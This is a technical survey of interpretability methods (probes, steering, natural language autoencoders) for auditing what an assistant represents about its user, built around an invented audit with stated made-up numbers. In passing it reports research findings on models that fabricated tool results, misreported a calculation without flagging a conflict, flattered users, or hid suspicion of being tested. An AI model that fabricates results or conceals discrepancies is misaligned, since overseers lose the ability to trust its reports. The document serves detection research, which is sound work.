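Holmov and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on stated attributes work on natural conversations. They put statements such as "I don't have much money" before unrelated tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. On Llama, these probes scored a macro-F1 of 0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on the model's inferred views in natural conversations, where chance is about 0.34. Scores fell from 0.98 to 0.39 on Qwen and from 0.98 to 0.40 on OLMo.

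The researchers conclude that stated cues can produce different representations than natural conversation does. A simpler explanation is that the probes learned the wording of the cues. Each attribute value had only four fixed phrasings, and the test paired these same phrasings with new tasks, so a probe could score 0.99 by recognising wording from its training data.

The reverse test supports this explanation. On Llama, probes trained on full activations from natural conversations scored 0.70 on new conversations and 0.72 on the stated cues, so the two kinds of representation must have much in common. On Qwen, the scores were 0.72 and 0.58, which makes a real difference more plausible. Either way, a probe's success on stated attributes is poor evidence that it will work on real users.

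### Assumptions about what users want

An assistant's assumptions about what a user wants may explain some sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe their "mental model" of a user by scoring nine dimensions from 0 to 1. Seven concern what the user is seeking: emotional support, companionship, belonging, information, practical help, validation and objectivity. The other two are whether the user is right and whether the user has more information about the situation than the model.

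The researchers trained linear probes to predict these scores from activations averaged over the user's prompt. Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each provided labels for the activations of Llama-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and Llama-8B also labelled its own. The seven combinations of labeller and model, across nine dimensions, gave 63 probes. The probes explained an average of 64% of the variation in the scores on Llama-70B and 50% on Llama-8B.

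A probe that predicts Gemini's score from Llama's activations must rely on something in the text that also affects Gemini's score, such as emotional language, because Llama's activations don't contain Gemini's view. On Llama-70B, the probes separated high from low scores with an average AUC between 0.81 and 0.85, whichever model supplied the labels. Most of this success could therefore come from features of the prompt that any capable model would detect. Cheng and colleagues caution that the directions may capture correlated linguistic features, and say they haven't established a unique internal state for each assumption.

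They then steered the models along the probes' directions at nine strengths and had a language model rate the answers for three kinds of social sycophancy. Steering towards the assumption that a user wants validation or emotional support made the answers more validating and less direct. Steering towards the assumption that the user wants information or practical help made them less validating and less likely to accept a flawed premise, though the effect on premises was small. Most of the reported rank correlations between strength and sycophancy were above 0.79 in absolute value, which means the ratings moved steadily in one direction as the strength increased, but these correlations don't measure how far the ratings moved.

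Contrary to the researchers' prediction, steering towards "the user is seeking objectivity" made the answers more indirect. The researchers suggest that reducing objectivity makes answers more opinionated and therefore more direct. This would make sense if the direction represented an objective writing style rather than the model's view of what the user wants. Similarly, the validation probe's direction could simply make the text warmer.

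Steering along directions trained on sycophancy itself reduced sycophancy by a similar amount, but lowered a separate measure of answer quality by more than 50% at worst, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. The assumption probes are therefore more useful for control. Their smaller effect on quality is weaker evidence that assumptions about the user cause the sycophancy, because one direction can damage a model less than another for many reasons.

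The models' representations of users also seem to differ from what people want from an assistant. For posts asking whether the writer was in the wrong, participants said that 68% of the writers were mainly seeking validation or emotional support. When other participants imagined putting the same questions to an AI, they expected such support in 54% of cases. The models' average scores for validation-seeking were above 0.72. These scores seem closer to the first group's answers than to the second's, but the two groups answered differently worded questions, and a score isn't directly comparable to a percentage.

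### What a user knows or has been told

None of these experiments tests whether a model represents the user as knowing a particular fact. They cover demographics, intentions, wishes and attitudes. Education and complexity of reasoning are related to knowledge, but a model could represent a user as a professor without representing whether she knows that her flight is cancelled.

The closest attribute is whether the user has more information than the model. In one example, GPT-4o scored it 0.7 because a woman asking about her boyfriend had firsthand knowledge. The attribute compares the user's knowledge with the model's in general and doesn't specify what she knows. Steering Llama-70B towards the view that the user is better informed also reduced its baseline accuracy on trivia questions. If the baseline questions contained no suggestion from the user, deference to the user can't explain the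 errors.

Attributes such as gender also rarely change during a conversation, while what the user has been told can change with every message. The forum study of Llama-3.2-3B offers a little evidence that a model's representation of its user can update during a conversation. When a new user took over and announced it, the age group the probe predicted changed almost immediately. Without an announcement, the change took up to about two turns on average. But the new user also wrote about different things, such as work deadlines instead of dinosaurs, so the probe may have been responding to the topic.

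The attributes in these studies were also chosen in advance. Tools that describe activations in words, such as *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), could in principle find views of the user that nobody thought to test for.

The public evidence on the most capable closed models is behavioural. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they take the user to be a recognised AI researcher. This shows that behaviour can depend on who the user appears to be, but it doesn't establish whether the model represents what that person knows.

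What a user has been told is in one respect easier to study than what the user is like, because the transcript shows what the assistant has said. Suppose an assistant looks up a parcel and finds that it is late. In one conversation it tells the user, and in a matched one it hasn't told her yet. A probe that separates the two may be detecting only whether the assistant has mentioned the delay. Two more versions would help separate what the assistant said from what the user knows. In one, the assistant's message fails to send, and in the other, the user says she has already heard about the delay from the courier. If the model represents what she knows, editing that representation should change whether it presents the delay as news, but not how it answers "Is the parcel late?"

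## Auditing an assistant's statement about what someone knows

An AI office assistant summarises an email thread and writes that Tom knows the new launch date, but Tom left the thread before the date changed. An auditor can see that the thread doesn't support the statement, but not why the model wrote it. The model may have lost track of who received what, or it may have kept track and still written that Tom knows the date.

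An audit has to compare what Tom knows, what the model represents him as knowing, and what the assistant says he knows. The table lists the possible faults when Tom doesn't know the date.

| Model represents Tom as knowing | Assistant says Tom knows | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| Yes | Yes | Tracking error: the model is wrong about Tom, and the statement matches its view |
| No | Yes | Misreport: the model is right about Tom, and the statement contradicts its view |
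| Yes | No | Lucky statement: the statement is true but contradicts the model's view |
| No view either way | Yes | Unfounded statement: nothing in the model supports it |

These faults need different remedies. A clearer record of who received each message might fix a tracking error, but it would do less for a misreport, because the model already has the right information. Lucky statements are easy to miss because the summary is correct, but the assistant may still act on its wrong view of what Tom knows and not send him the date.

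It can be hard to establish what Tom knows. The thread contains only what people sent there, and a colleague may have told him the new date over lunch. The assistant's statement that he knows it would then be true, but the assistant would still have had no grounds for it. As with an opponent's hidden card, it is fair to judge the statement by what the evidence supports. Here, the evidence supports the conclusion that Tom probably hasn't seen the new date.

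### An invented audit

The following audit and its numbers are invented. The auditor writes 200 pairs of threads. In one version of each pair, Tom is still on the thread when the date changes, and in the other he leaves just before. His colleague Priya stays on the thread in both.

The auditor trains a probe on separate threads to tell the two versions apart from the activation at the end of the thread, before the assistant writes anything. The baseline is a text classifier that uses word order. The auditor then copies a subspace of that activation from the version in which Tom stays into the version in which he leaves. The auditor predicts that the assistant will now write that Tom knows the date, instead of writing that he doesn't, and will no longer send it to him.

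| Test | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Probe tells whether Tom received the date | 94% | 92% from the text alone |
| Swap flips the statement about Tom | 142 of 200 pairs | 12 with random subspaces |
| Swap flips whether the assistant sends Tom the date | 44 of 200 pairs | 10 with random subspaces |
| Swap changes the statement about Priya | 10 of 200 pairs | Not measured |

**The probe does not show that the information is decodable.** Its accuracy differs from the text classifier's by two percentage points, or eight of the 400 threads. That is only about one standard error if the two make their mistakes on different threads. The swap is better evidence that the information is present, because the copied values could not have changed the statement so often without carrying something that differs between the two versions.

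The model uses the probed subspace to produce the statement. Swapping it flipped 142 statements, while swapping random subspaces flipped 12. But the two versions of the thread differ in whether Tom left as well as in whether he received the date, so the swap may have transferred only his departure. To separate the two, the auditor can add threads in which Tom leaves early but Priya forwards him the new date. If the subspace encodes whether he received the date, copying it from these threads should have the same effect as copying it from threads in which he stays.

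The evidence supports the claim that the model uses the representation as a record of what Tom knows. The assistant's statement about Priya changed in only 10 pairs, about as often as random edits changed the other outcomes. But the auditor still needs to ask the assistant for the launch date, because the edit may have made the model treat the old date as still valid. In that case, the assistant would also write that Tom knows the date, and its statement about Priya wouldn't change.

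**Whether the model's report agrees with what it uses is still open.** The swap changed the assistant's action (whether it sent Tom the date) more often than random edits did, but much less often than it changed the statement. The statement and the action may mostly depend on different information, or the action may have had few chances to flip. If the unedited assistant sends Tom the date in 60 of the 200 threads he leaves, 44 flips is 73% of them, about the same as the 71% for statements. If it sends him the date in 190, 44 flips is 23%. The auditor has to report how often the unedited assistant sends the date before drawing a conclusion.

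These results describe how the assistant usually works, so they don't identify the fault that produced the original statement. The swap could produce the predicted flip only in threads where the unedited assistant correctly wrote that Tom lacked the date. The assistant must therefore have been correct in at least 142 of the threads that Tom left, which makes the faulty statement an exception that needs its own test.

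The probe can't provide that test, because the auditor trained it on what Tom received, not on what the model represents about him. A better test is to find a matched thread in which the assistant correctly wrote that Tom lacked the date, and copy the activation in the subspace from that thread into the faulty one. If this corrects the statement, the original activation probably held the wrong value, which points to a tracking error. If the statement stays wrong, a misreport becomes more likely, provided the same edit works on other threads.

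### Descriptions of activations in plain English

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short English text. An auditor could run one at the end of Tom's thread and look for any mention that he missed the change. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the method in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train it as follows:

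1. Take an activation h from a middle or late layer of the model under study.
2. Insert h into a fixed prompt for the verbaliser, a copy of that model, which writes a description z.
3. Give only the description to the reconstructor, which consists of the earlier layers of another copy. It outputs a vector R(z).
4. Adjust both to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to good reconstructions.

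The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right],$$

where V(h) is the verbaliser's distribution over descriptions of h. This requires no labels.

Starting from plain copies of the model led to nonsensical text, so the researchers first fine-tuned both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. Claude was given a text and had to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end. The verbaliser therefore first learned to describe thoughts from another model's guesses, which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases. The reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations after this fine-tuning, and 60% to 80% after the full training.

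The loss does not reward a description for being true. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise trusting broad themes more than details, and giving more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, and that such a description can still be wrong about what the activation does. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related distinction on one released NLA, using the reconstructor to determine which of several descriptions best fitted an activation. The activation's own description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons.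 It beat copies of itself with one claim changed to something absent from the conversation only 60.2% of the time, which, with 35 such comparisons, is only about 1.5 standard errors above chance.

The test assumes that the original description is true, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. The result is still a reason for caution in Tom's case, because "Tom has the new date" and "Tom lacks the new date" differ in a single claim.

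### How Anthropic's researchers checked their findings

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat descriptions as a source of hypotheses, which they test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". The researchers later found training examples that paired English translations of prompts with replies in the original language.

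This is good support for their account of where the behaviour came from. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the user as Russian, because the activations may have represented only the language the model was about to reply in. An edit that changed the model's answers about the user's native language would help distinguish these two possibilities.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 for a sum, but the assistant reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. An attribution graph, which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the assistant gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but hadn't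 planned to deceive.

The reconstructor also makes it possible to edit an activation by editing English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a prompt with code that rewarded even numbers, and then asked for an odd one. The model usually answered with an even number. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, reconstructed both versions and steered along the difference,

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}).$$

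This produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. The edited text didn't mention which number to give, so the edit can't have worked just by promoting a word. But the model's behaviour in this setting was brittle, and the researchers couldn't replicate it reliably through the public version of the model. An auditor could try the same method on Tom's thread by changing "Tom is unaware of the new date" to "Tom is aware of the new date" and running the same checks as for any other edit.

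The hardest case to check was whether a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write this, since nobody can observe the suspicion directly. The researchers compared tests with ordinary use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, all of which should affect the suspicion. The descriptions generally changed as predicted. They mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected one.

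This supports using descriptions to compare conditions, though each manipulation has a weakness. Tests, realistic rewrites and ordinary conversations all use different words, so someone reading only the text might also tell them apart. Steering adds a vector directly to the activations that the verbaliser reads, so one would expect the descriptions to change. The researchers say that the measure is only directional, and that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

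### Whether a description adds anything to the transcript

Information about a model is privileged if someone can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting it. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether two earlier verbalisation methods, Patchscopes and LIT, provide any. In both, a second language model receives activations from the model under study and answers questions about them. Patchscopes needs no training when the two models are the same, while LIT fine-tunes the second model for the task.

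A typical question asked for the currency of a country mentioned in the original text. Li and colleagues compared LIT and Patchscopes with the same language model given only that text and the question. On Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only model and LIT both averaged 64% accuracy, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. On an 8B model from Mistral, the text-only model did better than both methods. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. Answers based on these reconstructions were as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks, so a verbaliser could succeed by recovering the text and then working out the answer itself.

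To find out whose knowledge the answers reflected, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. They then ran the test in reverse, with a verbaliser that had learned facts the studied model never saw. LIT still answered 12% to 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing may explain some of this, but the answers couldn't have come from the studied model's activations.

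Li and colleagues didn't test NLAs, and later results for other tools are more favourable. *Activation Oracles* (2025) tested models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, using a version of the same test with invented people. These models recovered facts that existed only in the studied model's parameters about 14% of the time for open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to conceal a secret word. It applied an NLA to the difference between each trained model's activations and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases.

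Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested inferences about people's hidden attributes more directly. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period in which a book's author wrote, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text. Yet Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen couldn't report but that a stronger model could find in the text.

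The thread already contains the evidence about what Tom received, so an auditor doesn't need a description for that. A description would be useful if it revealed that the model represents Tom as having the date when the thread implies he doesn't. A verbaliser that only recovers the text would get these cases wrong. Li and colleagues propose a similar test, using inputs on which the studied model and the verbaliser would give different answers.

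Bazzani and Mossing also built a test that resembles an audit for misreports. They gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool and kept the runs in which it invented a result without admitting it. They checked whether descriptions of the activations in the invented passage indicated a fabrication, with phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from honest transcripts indicated one. However, the detection rate varied too much between training runs to compare versions of the NLA.

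Even an accurate description may not show whether the information affected the answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed*, Sood asked models the same opinion questions with and without pressure towards one answer, then trained a simple word-based classifier on the NLA descriptions. The classifier predicted the direction of the pressure with an AUC of 0.814 and the model's answer with 0.992, but whether the pressure had changed the answer with only 0.601, no better than knowing the answer alone. For one kind of pressure, a claim that most people chose a certain option, a linear probe reached 0.859 while the descriptions gave 0.577, so the descriptions lacked information that the probe could recover.

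Sood also tested the common practice of having another language model grade the descriptions. He added a unique word to every description from a run in which the pressure had worked. The grader could have scored 100% by detecting that word, but it scored 43.0% on one NLA and 70.5% on the other. If a grader finds no mention of Tom in the descriptions, the auditor should check that the grader can detect such a mention when there is one.

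### Audits without access to activations

Auditors often can't read a model's activations, but they can change its prompt. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used such changes to test explanations of a model's behaviour. A predictor had to say whether an edit to the prompt would change what the model did, and none of three tools that read activations made it more accurate than the transcript alone. An auditor can test whether the assistant's statement depends on what Tom received by editing that detail in the prompt and checking whether the statement changes.

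If the auditor changes only whether Tom stays or leaves, an assistant could pass by following the simple rule that anyone who leaves the thread doesn't know the date. The auditor can detect this rule by testing a few more versions.

| Change to the thread | Does Tom have the new date? | Answer from the simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tom stays until the end | Yes | Yes |
| Tom leaves before the change | No | No |
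| Tom leaves after reading about the change | Yes | No |
| Tom leaves early, and Priya forwards him the date | Yes | No |
| Tom stays, but the message about the change goes only to Priya | No | Yes |

In each version, the auditor records both what the assistant writes about Tom and whether it sends him the date. If the statement changes with what Tom received but the action doesn't, the assistant has a problem that an auditor would miss by reviewing only its summaries.

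A model's statements and choices can disagree even within one reply. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek, in which two players choose between two actions at the same time. The seeker wins if the actions match, and the hider wins if they differ. In one set of games, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B had to predict its opponent's action and then name its own best reply. As the seeker, it named the reply that fitted its prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions, so the prediction it had just written apparently didn't determine its choices.

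An auditor can also give the model the information it should have worked out for itself. The opponents in the study were algorithms with explicit beliefs about what the model would do next, so Xie and colleagues knew the true value of each belief. They showed GPT-5.4 fixed game histories along with either its own estimate of the opponent's belief, the true value, or a value shuffled in from another game. The model then predicted the opponent's action and chose its own.

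GPT-5.4 chose the best reply to the opponent's actual probabilities in 36 of 54 decisions when it used its own estimates, and in 52 of 54 when it was given the true values. The mean squared error of its predictions also fell from 0.043 to 0.015 with the true values. GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using a correct belief than at inferring one. In a separate test, its estimates of the opponent's belief were less accurate than always answering 50%.

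Comparing true values with shuffled ones tests whether the correct content helped, since having any number to reason from might also improve the choices. True values reduced the expected loss from a poor choice by about 0.30 points per round relative to shuffled ones, in a game where a win counts +1 and a loss −1. In a different experiment, on a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning, true and shuffled beliefs led to different actions in 62 of 600 decisions, but the model chose the best action equally often with both, so it did not benefit from the beliefs being correct.

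The GPT-5.4 result comes from only six games, and nine decisions from one game aren't independent. The task is also easy once the belief is known. A seeking opponent that expects the model to choose action 1 will probably choose 1 itself, so the model should choose 0. Xie and colleagues note that a simple rule like this could explain the result, and that changing a supplied value isn't an intervention on the model's neural state. The experiment also can't show whether the model forms a belief about the opponent when nobody supplies one.

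For the office assistant, the auditor could add a note about whether Tom received the new date. If a correct note fixes both the statement and the action, the assistant can use the information and probably failed to work it out from the thread. If the statement improves but the assistant still doesn't send Tom the date, at least part of the fault is in how it acts on the information. A shuffled note will often be correct by chance because it has only two possible values, so the auditor should report results for correct and incorrect notes separately.

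### Wording for an audit report

The wording of a finding should match the strongest test that the assistant passed. The examples below assume that each test succeeded and that the auditor ran the relevant baselines.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | "The assistant wrote that Tom knows the new date. Nobody on the thread had sent it to him." |
| Changed prompts | "The assistant's statement depends on whether the thread shows Tom receiving the date." |
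| Correct and incorrect notes | "The assistant can use a correct record of what Tom received." |
| Description of activations, not yet confirmed | "An automated description suggests that the model represents Tom as unaware of the change. We are treating this as a lead." |
| Probe beats the text baseline | "The activations contain information about whether Tom received the date. We haven't tested whether the assistant uses it." |
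| Edit beats random edits | "The assistant's statement about Tom depends on the activations we edited." |
| The same edit leaves answers about Priya and the date unchanged | "When the assistant writes about Tom, it uses this information as information about what he knows." |
| The same edit also changes the assistant's action towards Tom in a matching way | "What the assistant says about Tom agrees with the information that guides how it treats him." |

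In the invented audit, the auditor could report that the statement depends on the edited activations and that the effect appears specific to Tom. The auditor would also have to report that nobody has yet checked the answer about the launch date or counted how many of the assistant's actions could have flipped.

"The assistant knew that Tom had missed the change" is a stronger claim about one thread, and it requires evidence from that thread that the model represented Tom as not knowing the date when it wrote that he did. "The assistant lied" also requires evidence that the assistant meant to mislead the reader, which none of these tests provides.
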